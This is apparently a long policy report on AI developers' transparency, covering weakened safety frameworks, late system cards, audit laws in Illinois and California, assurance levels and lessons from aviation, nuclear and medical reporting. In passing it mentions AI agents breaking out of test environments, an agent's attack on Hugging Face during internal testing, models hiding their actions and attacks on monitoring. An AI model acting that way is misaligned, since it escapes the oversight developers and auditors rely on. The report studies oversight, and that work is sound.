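A written promise is still useful because outsiders can see a company weaken it. In February 2025, xAI's draft framework committed the company to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain cases. By August, the wording was "we may notify". Google DeepMind also replaced firm language with "may" in places. Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for these changes, whereas Anthropic published long explanations when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Few people besides specialist researchers would compare two versions of a framework line by line, so this scrutiny depends on someone funding those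 researchers.

### Models released without a system card

Three releases in 2025 show how companies have put off publication or avoided it.

- **Gemini 2.5 Pro.** Google opened the model to the public on 25 March without a card. It said that the release was experimental and that a card would follow when the model became generally available. It published a short one in mid-April, about three weeks after people had started using the model.
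- **GPT-4.1.** OpenAI began selling the model to software developers on 14 April. It said there would be no separate system card because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model.
- **Grok 4.** xAI released the model on 9 July without a card, although its framework had committed it to sharing evaluation results, as Stelling and colleagues note. A card followed about six weeks later. xAI does not appear to have explained the delay.

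Google and OpenAI both relied on labels they had chosen themselves. Neither explanation is absurd, since a small update to an older model may not need a hundred pages of new tests. But calling Google's model experimental did not change what the public could do with it. A better rule would require a model card on the day outsiders can first use the model, with a shorter card for a minor update. SB 53 now requires a report with each new frontier model, though developers can still release models below the compute threshold without one.

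People did object to the missing cards. Sixty British parliamentarians signed a letter in August 2025 accusing Google of breaking the promise it made at the Seoul summit, and researchers at rival companies criticised xAI over Grok 4. There is no sign that either company lost many customers. A card published weeks after a model's release is also too late to influence the decision to release it or to warn its first users.

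Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview before most readers could use the model. This early description of its dangerous abilities gave outsiders time to prepare for similar models from other companies. Such descriptions are probably most useful at that stage.

### Helping attackers

Publication can also do harm. A card that explains exactly how testers got past a safeguard is an information hazard, but a summary can safely report that they got past it, how long they took and whether the developer has fixed the weakness.

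Where a summary isn't enough, the company can redact the dangerous passage and state why, as SB 53 requires. Under its framework, xAI can also give unredacted versions to vetted outside testers or government agencies. But readers can't tell whether a blacked-out paragraph would have helped an attacker or embarrassed the company, so someone independent has to read the original.

### Rewarding companies that test less

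Publication can also discourage companies from looking for problems, just as a duty to report AI events to investors might. Suppose two companies have models that each misbehave in 2% of tests. The first runs 5,000 tests and publishes 100 failures, while the second runs 100 tests and publishes two. The models are equally bad, but a headline about 100 failures will hurt the first company more.

The second company could also miss a rare problem completely. If a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 tests, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent tests is:

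1 − 0.999^*n*

The chance is more than 99% with 5,000 tests but less than 10% with 100, so with 100 tests the careless developer would probably publish a clean result and believe it.

Medicine has had a similar problem. New York and Pennsylvania published report cards on heart surgery, and research cited by Fung and colleagues linked the report cards to an increase in operations on healthier patients. A surgeon can improve a published death rate by turning away the sickest patients, much as a developer can improve a system card by leaving out the hardest tests.

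Publishing the number of tests, the hours spent and the testers' level of access would let readers see that the second developer had done very little testing, but it would not force that developer to do more. For that to happen, a government or a large customer has to require certain tests from every developer, and somebody has to check that they were run properly.

### Overwhelming ordinary readers

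The last objection is that most people can't use even an accurate technical document. American employers have had to give workers data sheets on hazardous chemicals since the 1980s. Studies found that workers understood only about 60% of the information and that many sheets were inaccurate. Yet in one survey 30% of employers had switched to safer chemicals in response, and the sheets became a useful way for manufacturers to inform their business customers.

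A document can protect people who never read it if an expert with some power does. A system card may work this way. If a hospital's security team reads in the card that a model sometimes hides its actions, the team can refuse to give the model access to patient records, and patients benefit without knowing the card exists.

Other experts can explain the documents to everyone else. Environmental groups turned the Toxics Release Inventory into rankings that residents could search by postcode. Journalists and researchers do similar work for AI, but they can also mislead people, as the rankings of polluters by weight did. They also disagree with each other. Stelling and colleagues put Meta just ahead of Google DeepMind, at 21% to 20%, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The scores differed because Stelling and colleagues graded only the frameworks, while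 AI Lab Watch looked at safety work more broadly. A reader who saw only one of these rankings could easily take it for a general verdict on safety.

Mortgage lending shows how much more intermediaries can achieve when they have leverage. Since 1975, American banks have had to publish where they lend, and later rules added the race and income of applicants. Few borrowers study these figures, but advocacy groups have used them to build cases against particular banks and negotiate better lending. The banks had a strong reason to listen, because regulators consider the same records when a bank applies to merge. Fung and colleagues rated this system highly effective.

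No comparable decision depends on an AI developer's transparency score. Governments could change that through their own purchasing, for example by refusing to buy any model released without a system card.

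## Can standards bodies and independent assessors check what is disclosed?

Readers of system cards can't easily compare companies or find out whether a card is true. Standards bodies can make comparison easier by writing common definitions, tests and forms, but they seldom receive a company's confidential information and have no power to punish it. Independent assessors examine confidential material and tell outsiders whether the company's claims are true.

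Standards bodies and independent assessors need each other. Two assessors without a common standard may reach different verdicts on the same evidence, and a company that nobody checks can fill in a standard form however it likes.

### What the standards cover

The best-known certification for a company's handling of AI is to ISO/IEC 42001, an international management standard published in December 2023. The company must have an AI policy, give named people responsibility for it, assess the risks of its systems, keep records and correct faults. An outside certification body checks that the company does so, then normally returns every year. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained the certificate.

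An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't mean that any model is safe, because the standard sets no limit on dangerous capabilities and prescribes no test for them. A developer whose agents broke out of a test environment could probably keep its certificate if it recorded the failure and followed its own procedure for fixing it.

European standards have more legal force. Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a company complies if it follows a standard the European Commission has formally recognised. CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies writing most of these standards, missed their 2025 deadline, and the EU has since postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The standards concern uses such as hiring and medical devices, so even the finished versions won't cover how to test a frontier model for hacking ability. The Code of Practice does more for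 frontier models, since it requires signatories to undergo independent evaluation. But the requirement applies only to the extent that they can find qualified assessors, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*.

In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation both develops guidance, including work on standards for AI agents, and tests companies' models under voluntary agreements. The combination is useful because people who test models know which definitions work in practice. But the centre can't compel developers to take part, and Brundage and colleagues found that governments seldom publish much about their tests.

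A shared definition of a control incident could already improve disclosure, and the voluntary practices that three US agencies issued in October 2026 provide one. If every developer counted incidents by that definition, readers could compare OpenAI's total of more than 80 with a rival's.

The most ambitious shared reporting form comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. In February 2025 it launched a questionnaire for companies that follow the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct for advanced AI. It covers subjects such as risk assessment, security, incident management and the labelling of AI-generated content. About 20 organisations submitted answers in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese technology companies.

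The OECD publishes the companies' answers together, so anyone can read them side by side without searching separate websites. But companies answer mostly in their own words, and the OECD doesn't audit what they write. If two companies both report testing their models with outside experts, a reader can't tell which one tests more rigorously.

Illinois will require large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so software could put them side by side. The figures would still come from different tests, so a useful standard would also have to show how thoroughly each company tested.

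### What an assessor needs to see

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on deep and secure access to information the public can't see. They propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to indicate how much confidence readers should place in an audit.

| Level | Access | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Rough cost |
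|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months of testing one system, with some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests expose | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months of work, with samples of training and test logs, safety documents and staff interviews | Careless practices; selective reporting of good results | Problems in areas the auditor didn't sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
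| 3: high | Several years, with full access to all models and to safety decisions as the company makes them | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous checks by several teams, with tamper-evident logs and short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

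An assessor checking OpenAI's claim that Astra refused 91.5% of jailbreak requests would do more at each level. At the first, it would run its own jailbreak tests on whatever model OpenAI supplied. At the second, it would also repeat some of OpenAI's tests, look for results the company had left out and check that customers were getting the tested model. At the third, it would keep watching while OpenAI changed the model and its filters. At the fourth, it would try to detect a secret copy of the model running without filters.

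The paper recommends the first level for all frontier AI and, in the near term, the second for the companies closest to the state of the art. It estimated in January 2026 that the second level could be ready by the middle of the year, given enough investment. The third might follow in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. The cost estimates are also rough, but $1 million is a small sum for any developer that the state laws count as large, so cost is a weak argument against second-level audits of these companies.

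An audit can be accurate about one product and still mislead people about the company. The auditor might examine the well-protected public model while staff use a riskier one internally, or the company might give the model a new tool a week after the audit. Components that are safe separately can also be dangerous in combination, and strong security for customers' accounts doesn't make up for poor security around model weights. An audit of OpenAI's public products could have missed the July attack on Hugging Face, because the attack began in an internal test with the usual filters off. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

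They also want auditors to be able to widen an investigation when they find something unexpected, and to list anything they had to leave out. METR and Redwood Research could not freely widen their investigation at OpenAI because they had agreed not to examine how well its safeguards worked.

Under the proposal, the company's board and senior executives would receive the full report, as would regulators in some cases. The public would get a summary of the audit's scope, assurance level and conclusions, with the auditor's confirmation that the summary was fair. That confirmation would help with redactions, because someone independent would have read the missing passages. METR has already done this for Anthropic, reviewing an unredacted safety document and stating publicly whether the redactions were reasonable.

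Many contributors to the paper work for organisations that test AI models or sell related services, and they would benefit from compulsory audits. That is a reason to question their forecasts about readiness and demand. Their account of what assessors can't detect with each kind of access is easier to trust, because it limits what these organisations can claim for their own work.

### Illinois makes audits compulsory

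Illinois became the first American state to require regular audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Capitol News Illinois reported that New York's version required one audit when a developer first became large enough, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that neither New York nor California requires independent audits.

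The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The process has five main steps:

1. The developer chooses an auditor with experience of using experts in frontier AI safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other.
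2. The developer pays, but the payment can't depend on the result.
3. The auditor sees everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can make it work on the premises and forbid it to copy material or take notes.
4. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material failures and assesses the company's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report.
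5. Within 30 days, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

The audit in the Illinois act covers only one section of the act, although Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes it as covering compliance with the act's obligations. That section contains the duty to send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use, so an auditor should notice if a company never sent them. California has no such check. The Illinois section also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. But the duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so the auditor isn't required to check whether the company reported every incident it should have.

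A developer could also pass with a weak safety framework, because the auditor checks whether the company has a framework that addresses the listed subjects and whether it keeps the promises it wrote. The frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded scored low, with a median of 18%.

The redactions are another weakness. Officials can ask to see the report, but the developer may withhold passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety. The act exempts unredacted reports from public-records requests, which suggests that legislators expected the state to receive some, but it doesn't guarantee officials a complete copy. So the auditor may be the only outsider who knows what the developer removed, and the act doesn't require the auditor to confirm that the redactions were justified.

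Any federal rule that replaces the Illinois requirements will have to include an equivalent independent audit. The external auditor in September's White House accord probably wouldn't count, because the accord isn't legally binding.

### California approves assessors first

A California law signed in September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in AI risk. The agency must publish its criteria by 1 January 2028. Designated organisations will report every year on their methods and on changes to their funding, and can lose their status for misrepresentation, conflicts of interest or poor security.

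Developers don't have to hire an independent assessor. A developer that does can mention the audit in court if someone sues over harm from its model, but the court doesn't have to treat it as proof that the company was careful. This gives companies some reason to volunteer for an audit without making them immune from liability.

According to the California State Assembly's analysis, an earlier version of the bill would also have created a commission to write minimum standards for legal compliance and more demanding ones for safety. The final law has no commission. It directs the agency to consider existing standards, and applicants propose the tests and measures they intend to use. Two approved organisations could therefore test similar models in quite different ways.

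A companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), creates a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of compliance with California law, and anyone can report an auditor for misconduct. Auditors may not seek or accept a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would have extended this ban for 12 months after the audit. The shorter ban places less of a burden on a small profession, but an auditor could still be lenient with a company in the hope of being hired there the following month.

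Illinois's first audits are due a year before California has to open its register, so developers will choose auditors before either state has an official list of them. Governor Newsom has ordered California's agencies to move faster on both laws. According to Random Lengths News, the recommendations he released in November would also require independent testing and verification at every stage of a model's life and have the state, rather than companies, set baseline standards. State standards would fix the weakness in Illinois's approach, because an auditor could fail a company whose own promises were too modest.

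### Evaluators inside the company

Developers have also offered to let assessors in without a law requiring it. When Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026, he committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer over a long period. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would host them too.

An embedded evaluator can watch a company make a decision, while an ordinary auditor has to reconstruct the decision from records. METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found new weaknesses, which suggests that a longer stay might reveal more.

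But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also end their access, and it decides which rooms and meetings they may enter and which logs they may read. The pledges would deserve much more trust if each company published its agreement with the evaluators, including who pays them, what they may investigate and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. Evaluators who can't publish may still help the developer's engineers, but even with full access they can't tell outsiders whether a claim is true.

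The third level of Brundage and colleagues' scheme also requires that someone other than the company under examination pay the evaluator, even if the evaluator has complete access.

### An experiment on who pays the auditor

The main objection to private auditing is that a company can choose a lenient auditor and reward it with more work. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

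An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested the effect of changing the incentives. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there had hired private auditors to measure their emissions three times a year and send a report to the state regulator. The system had safeguards, some of which Illinois lacks. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. They couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certification for false reports.

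The audit system still worked badly. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably inventing readings.

For two years from 2009, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change the rules for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random. The other factories kept the old system. The new rules had four parts:

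- **Random assignment.** The researchers chose each factory's auditor by lottery.
- **Central payment.** A common fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter received 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

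Near the end of the second year, the colleges also checked factories under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of these factories were within the legal limit for soot and other fine particles, but the colleges found that 59% were over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

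Across all the pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported about 29% of readings as legal. The new rules cut that by about 23 percentage points:

29% − 23% = 6%

False reports fell by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution under the new rules. This makes it unlikely that the experiment simply attracted more honest auditors.

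About six months after the last audits, factories under the new rules polluted less than those under the old ones, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). The dirtiest factories improved most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. In the year before the experiment, it had punished about 10% of the factories by cutting off their water or electricity at least once.

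The experiment can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because the factories received all four together. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another. For example, a factory can bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody checks the readings, and checks do less good if auditors still need a reputation for leniency to win customers. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that qualifications and the threat of losing a licence aren't enough when the company chooses and pays its auditor.

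### Applying it with few assessors

Central payment would be the easiest measure to apply to AI. Each large developer could pay a fee to a state-run fund, which would pay the auditors. If ten developers each paid $1 million for a second-level audit, repeating a fifth of the work would add roughly $2 million in total. A fund would also help with auditors' dependence on a few clients in a small market. In other industries, a common warning sign is a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers would need at least ten clients to stay within the 10% limit, and there may not be ten such developers for all the auditors to share.

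Random assignment is harder because few people can do the work. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised safety-testing organisations have only a few hundred people working on frontier AI. METR has about 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, has 15 to 20. A lottery might send a biology specialist to audit a company's cybersecurity. The state could instead pick assessors at random within each speciality and let a developer reject one only for a documented conflict of interest, such as current work for a rival. One lead auditor could combine the specialists' findings.

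Back-checks should be done by people who won't compete for the audits. In Gujarat, colleges that audited a different class of factory did the back-checks. Government testing institutes could do them for AI, with help from university researchers, whom Brundage and colleagues want trained for audit work. A second team can rerun a jailbreak test if the company keeps an exact copy of the model and its settings. It can't easily repeat an interview about safety culture, so it would have to review the first team's notes, but Illinois lets developers forbid auditors to take notes.

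Paying auditors for accuracy would be the hardest part of pollution auditing to apply to AI. Two honest teams measuring emissions from the same chimney should get similar readings, but when two honest teams test the same AI model, one might find a dangerous behaviour that the other missed by chance. It would be fairer to judge auditors over many claims, and to penalise them for reporting tests they hadn't run.

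Illinois would probably have to amend its law to adopt a lottery, since the act requires each developer to retain its own auditor. California could begin sooner, because its agency is still writing the criteria for verification organisations and could require them to accept random back-checks as a condition of approval.

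## What has confidential reporting achieved in aviation, nuclear power and medicine?

Staff in a dangerous business see most of what goes wrong before any outsider does, because auditors visit for only a few weeks or months. Several industries have promised confidentiality to encourage people to report problems. In American aviation and nuclear power this seems to have worked well, though nobody can say how many accidents it prevented. In medicine, a confidential channel stopped surgeons from learning how often one of their tools failed. These systems differed mainly in what they kept secret.

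### Pilots report to NASA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia on its way into Dulles Airport, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

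The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, started a reporting programme in May 1975. But the FAA can also suspend a pilot's licence, which gives pilots a good reason not to confess to it. In April 1976 NASA, which does aviation research but punishes nobody, took over receiving the reports. The FAA still pays for the system, now called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* sets out how it works:

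1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or flight attendant describes an incident on a form. A strip at the top holds the person's name and address.
2. Two analysts with aviation experience read the report within five working days.
3. If they see a hazard, they send an alert, without names, to whoever can fix it.
4. An analyst may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip as proof of filing, removes anything that could identify the reporter and destroys the original.
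5. Selected reports go into a public database, and NASA prints extracts in a monthly newsletter.

The returned strip can protect a pilot's licence. If the pilot filed a report within 10 days, the FAA may still record a violation but won't impose a fine or a suspension. This protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or cases that reveal incompetence. The pilot must also have had no violation on record in the previous five years.

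NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. It has issued more than 8,150 alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. Many of the problems are small but could plausibly kill someone. In 2023, for instance, an alert led the FAA to discover that two of its charts, one of them for controllers, gave different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting at a point near Chicago. The reports also helped shape the 1981 rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation during critical stages of a flight.

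NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard, and it admits that the number of accidents its reporting system has prevented is "unknowable". Every American pilot could use the system from the start, so researchers have no comparison group like the unregistered mines in the Dodd-Frank study.

The reports are also a poor guide to how often safety problems occur. NASA does not verify them, as its *ASRS Database Online* warns. Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695 of the 8,846 reports in February 2026 and mechanics sent 260, a difference that reflects who files reports more than who makes mistakes. Reports fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. When they passed 100,000 in 2023, NASA called this a sign of a healthy safety culture, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. That may be right, but more dangerous flying could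 also produce more reports.

Reading so many reports takes money. The news site InvestigateWest once found that about ten part-time experts reviewed every report but fully processed only 20%, after years of flat funding. Even so, pilots have kept reporting, probably because NASA has kept its promise of confidentiality. After 1.4 million reports, the agency said it had never exposed a reporter's identity.

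Accident reporting is separate and compulsory. An aircraft's operator must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent investigator, of an accident or certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. The board publishes its findings. In 2025 it adopted 1,436 investigative reports and issued 131 safety recommendations, according to its *2025 Annual Report to Congress*.

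This division gives some support to the Frontier Model Forum's view that near misses suit voluntary channels. But airlines don't control aviation's voluntary channel. A pilot can report a near miss to NASA whether or not the airline wants it known.

### Nuclear executives hear each other's grades

Nuclear power companies set up their own confidential system. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, a presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards. That December the utilities created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation whose board consists mainly of their chief executives.

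*Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011) examined INPO as a possible model for oil drilling. INPO then had about 400 staff and a yearly budget of $99 million. Every two years, it sent about 20 inspectors to each of the country's 66 nuclear sites for two weeks. Roughly two-thirds of the inspectors were on loan from the industry, but those borrowed for a single visit could not come from the utility under inspection. INPO posted useful lessons on a private website for all the plants, without naming the site they came from.

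INPO also graded each site from 1, the best, to 5. At a yearly conference, its president took the chief executives of all 26 utilities into a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain why on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, though INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. At dinner, in front of everyone else, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1. "When the CEO of INPO calls you, you call him back immediately," one executive said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

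A bad grade can also cost a company money, even though its neighbours and shareholders never see it. The industry's mutual insurer may read the grades at INPO's office but may not take copies, and it charges the best sites lower premiums. It would quickly consider dropping a utility that left INPO.

*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees's study of INPO, explains why utilities that competed for reputation, if not for sales, accepted all this. The oil spill commission drew on the study. Before Three Mile Island, each utility had behaved like "an island unto itself". Executives learned from the accident that one badly run plant could threaten the whole industry. Rees also thought that INPO's ability to persuade utilities depended on the backing of a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

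The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania is a good test of that argument. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems there, including employees asleep on the job. A year later, INPO concluded that the owner, Philadelphia Electric, was still getting worse, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. The company drew up improvement plans in 1985 and 1986, and in June 1986 the NRC proposed a $200,000 penalty for operators' errors. The NRC ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987.

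The oil spill commission presents this as the moment INPO proved its power. In its account, INPO's concerns prompted the shutdown, and an INPO panel then criticised the company's restart plan so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs. The NRC's chairman attributed the shutdown order to an investigation that found operators persistently inattentive in the control room and managers who failed to correct them. Both accounts could be true, but INPO had known of serious problems for 27 months before the shutdown. People living near the plant couldn't read INPO's findings during that time, and the executives left only after the regulator had acted.

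Nuclear plants did improve. In World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, INPO's chief executive, Jim Ellis, said that a typical reactor had gone from about seven automatic shutdowns a year in the 1980s to none, and that workers' radiation exposure had fallen to a sixth of its earlier level. INPO was not the only cause, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island and utilities earn more from plants that run without interruption. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether an institute funded by the industry can judge it impartially, though INPO does give 10% to 15% of sites low ratings of 3 or 4.

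INPO's confidential reviews supplement public reporting rather than replace it. A plant must notify the NRC within one hour if it declares an emergency, four hours if it has an unplanned reactor shutdown, and eight hours if a safety barrier is seriously degraded. The NRC publishes most of these notices on its website, often within a day or so, and plants have 60 days to send a written analysis of many events. The public can therefore learn that a reactor shut down, but INPO's grades of how well the plant is managed stay private.

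Self-policing has a worse record where the government stepped back. The oil spill commission described an SEC programme that, from 2004, let large investment banks assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended it in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed". The commission also described a voluntary plan that electric utilities had offered, in place of regulation, for storing toxic coal ash. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the waste.

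### Surgeons search a nearly empty database

Makers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes reports in a database called MAUDE. In the late 1990s, about 15 people at the FDA were reading thousands of reports a month, many of them almost identical. The FDA therefore let some manufacturers send a spreadsheet of familiar problems, usually every quarter. Deaths still had to go into MAUDE, with limited exceptions.

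This was a sensible answer to overload, since a reviewer can spot a sudden rise more easily in a table than in a thousand separate forms. But the spreadsheets didn't go into MAUDE. The agency published the list of exempt devices at first, when there were only a few, and later stopped publishing it.

Surgical staplers, which cut and seal tissue, were one of them. After a stapler locked up during an appendix operation, the surgeon Douglas Kwazneski searched MAUDE and found nothing. He then surveyed leading surgeons, and more than two-thirds had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had. In 2016 the public database received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000.

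KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* made this public in March 2019. The reporters had searched public records for passing references to "exemptions" and filed freedom-of-information requests, one of which the government expected to take 22 months. After months of questions, the FDA confirmed that the programme existed. Robert Califf, who had run the agency until 2017, said he had never heard of it. The programme had received at least 1.1 million incident reports since 2016.

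The secrecy also affected which products doctors bought. A former manager at a device company told the reporters that salespeople could print out only the public reports about a device and leave out the rest. Even the entries in MAUDE could be misleading. A separate exemption for injuries alleged in lawsuits let makers of pelvic mesh file one public "injury" report with an attached spreadsheet listing as many as 1,175 patients.

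According to KFF Health News' *More Than Half Of Surgical Stapler Malfunctions Went To Hidden FDA Database*, 56,000 of nearly 110,000 reports of stapler problems from 2011 to 2018 had not been public, so doctors had not seen about half of them. These figures aren't a failure rate, because nobody has compared them with the number of operations, and a report doesn't prove that the device was at fault. The FDA had all the reports but kept staplers in its lowest-risk category, along with bandages and tongue depressors, and outsiders could not challenge that decision without the numbers.

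After the news reports, the FDA quickly ended the programme and, on 21 June 2019, published two decades of data (Brennan, 2019, *FDA Releases 20 Years of Data on Medical Device Adverse Event Reports*). KFF Health News counted 5.7 million reports, while MedTech Dive put the total at more than six million. The data came in compressed files, one for each year (Lenz, 2019, *FDA Updates MDR Program in an Effort to Increase Transparency*), so few surgeons are likely to have looked through them. The agency also advised against using staplers on large blood vessels, and in October 2021 it moved staplers to a stricter risk category.

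Shuren, the head of the FDA's device centre, defended the old programme in *Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*. He wrote that its 108 exemptions covered well-known risks, often already on the product's label, and left staff free to look for new ones. But a surgeon who knows that a stapler can fail may still want to know that it fails thousands of times a year. The programme that replaced the old one still lets manufacturers report malfunctions in summary, but the summaries are public and can't include deaths or serious injuries. So the agency could have saved its staff the same work without hiding anything.

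NASA's aviation programme keeps reporters' identities confidential but publishes the hazards they report, while the FDA's programme kept the hazards themselves from the public. California's SB 53 is closer to the FDA's programme, because it keeps AI incident reports confidential and provides for anonymised yearly totals. If the state office that receives the reports misjudged a danger, as the FDA seems to have done with surgical staplers, outsiders would have little chance of noticing.

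### What AI developers tell each other

AI developers also have a confidential channel of their own. On 28 March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its member companies had signed an agreement to share safety information, in Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. In May 2026 the Forum's six members were still the only companies taking part. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

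- **Vulnerabilities:** ways to defeat a model's safeguards, such as jailbreaks, or to corrupt its training data.
- **Threats:** people trying to get into or manipulate models, and the methods they use.
- **Capabilities of concern:** abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, for example by helping to make weapons, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

According to the Frontier Model Forum, a company that receives such information may use it only for nine listed safety or security purposes, including testing models, strengthening safeguards and preparing for incidents. A company may train its model on examples that fix a known safety gap, but may not use the information to make the model more capable. This limit would be hard to enforce, because an engineer who hears that a rival's model can find flaws in a hardened browser can't forget that this is possible when planning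 the next training run.

The Frontier Model Forum calls the first year of its members' information-sharing agreement promising. According to *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, which helped them make their models safer. They also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate research or an attack.

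Outsiders can't check any of this, though it is plausible. The Forum doesn't say how many warnings members have sent, how soon after a discovery they sent them, or whether any fixes resulted. Outsiders also can't tell whether every member contributes or some only receive warnings. INPO's grades are secret too, but an insurer reads them, and INPO tells the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. The Forum doesn't appear to have any such outside reader.

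Events in the summer of 2026 tested the agreement, which OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed. Anthropic searched its test logs after the attack on Hugging Face became public news. It may also have received a private warning, but outsiders can trace how the lesson passed from one member to another only through what was published. The agreement's three categories also don't include incidents. An agent's break-in might qualify as a capability of concern, if the company that ran the agent chose to classify it as one.

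### A handful of rivals

Aviation's reporting system benefits from a huge number of similar events. Some AI problems also recur in large numbers. People constantly invent jailbreaks, and one that works on one company's model often works on another's, so the Forum's members should gain a lot from pooling them.

Break-ins by agents are much rarer, and removing the company's name from a report would do little to hide its identity when only six companies could have written it. INPO's example suggests that a small group can manage without anonymity, since its 26 chief executives hear each other's grades. An AI version might send engineers from several developers and some independent experts to inspect a rival's test environment, then grade it in front of the other chief executives.

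Another option is to collect reports from individual employees, as NASA does. A few large developers employ thousands of people between them, whose staff would notice many small failures that never become company incidents. But the FAA's waiver, which protects pilots from the regulator that licenses them, wouldn't suit AI researchers well, because they have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear their employer. They would need protection from dismissal and from lawsuits over confidentiality agreements, even when only three people could have known about the problem.

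Someone trustworthy would also have to receive the reports. The Forum answers to the companies, so it can't be the independent recipient that NASA is in aviation. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has the technical skill and no power to fine anyone, but it belongs to the department that put Anthropic's models under export controls in June 2026 after hearing of a safeguard failure. A company would be rash to describe its own failures to that department without a legal barrier between the testers and the officials who impose controls. NASA and the FAA are separate agencies, and a pilot worried about reporting can understand that much more easily than a legal barrier within one department.

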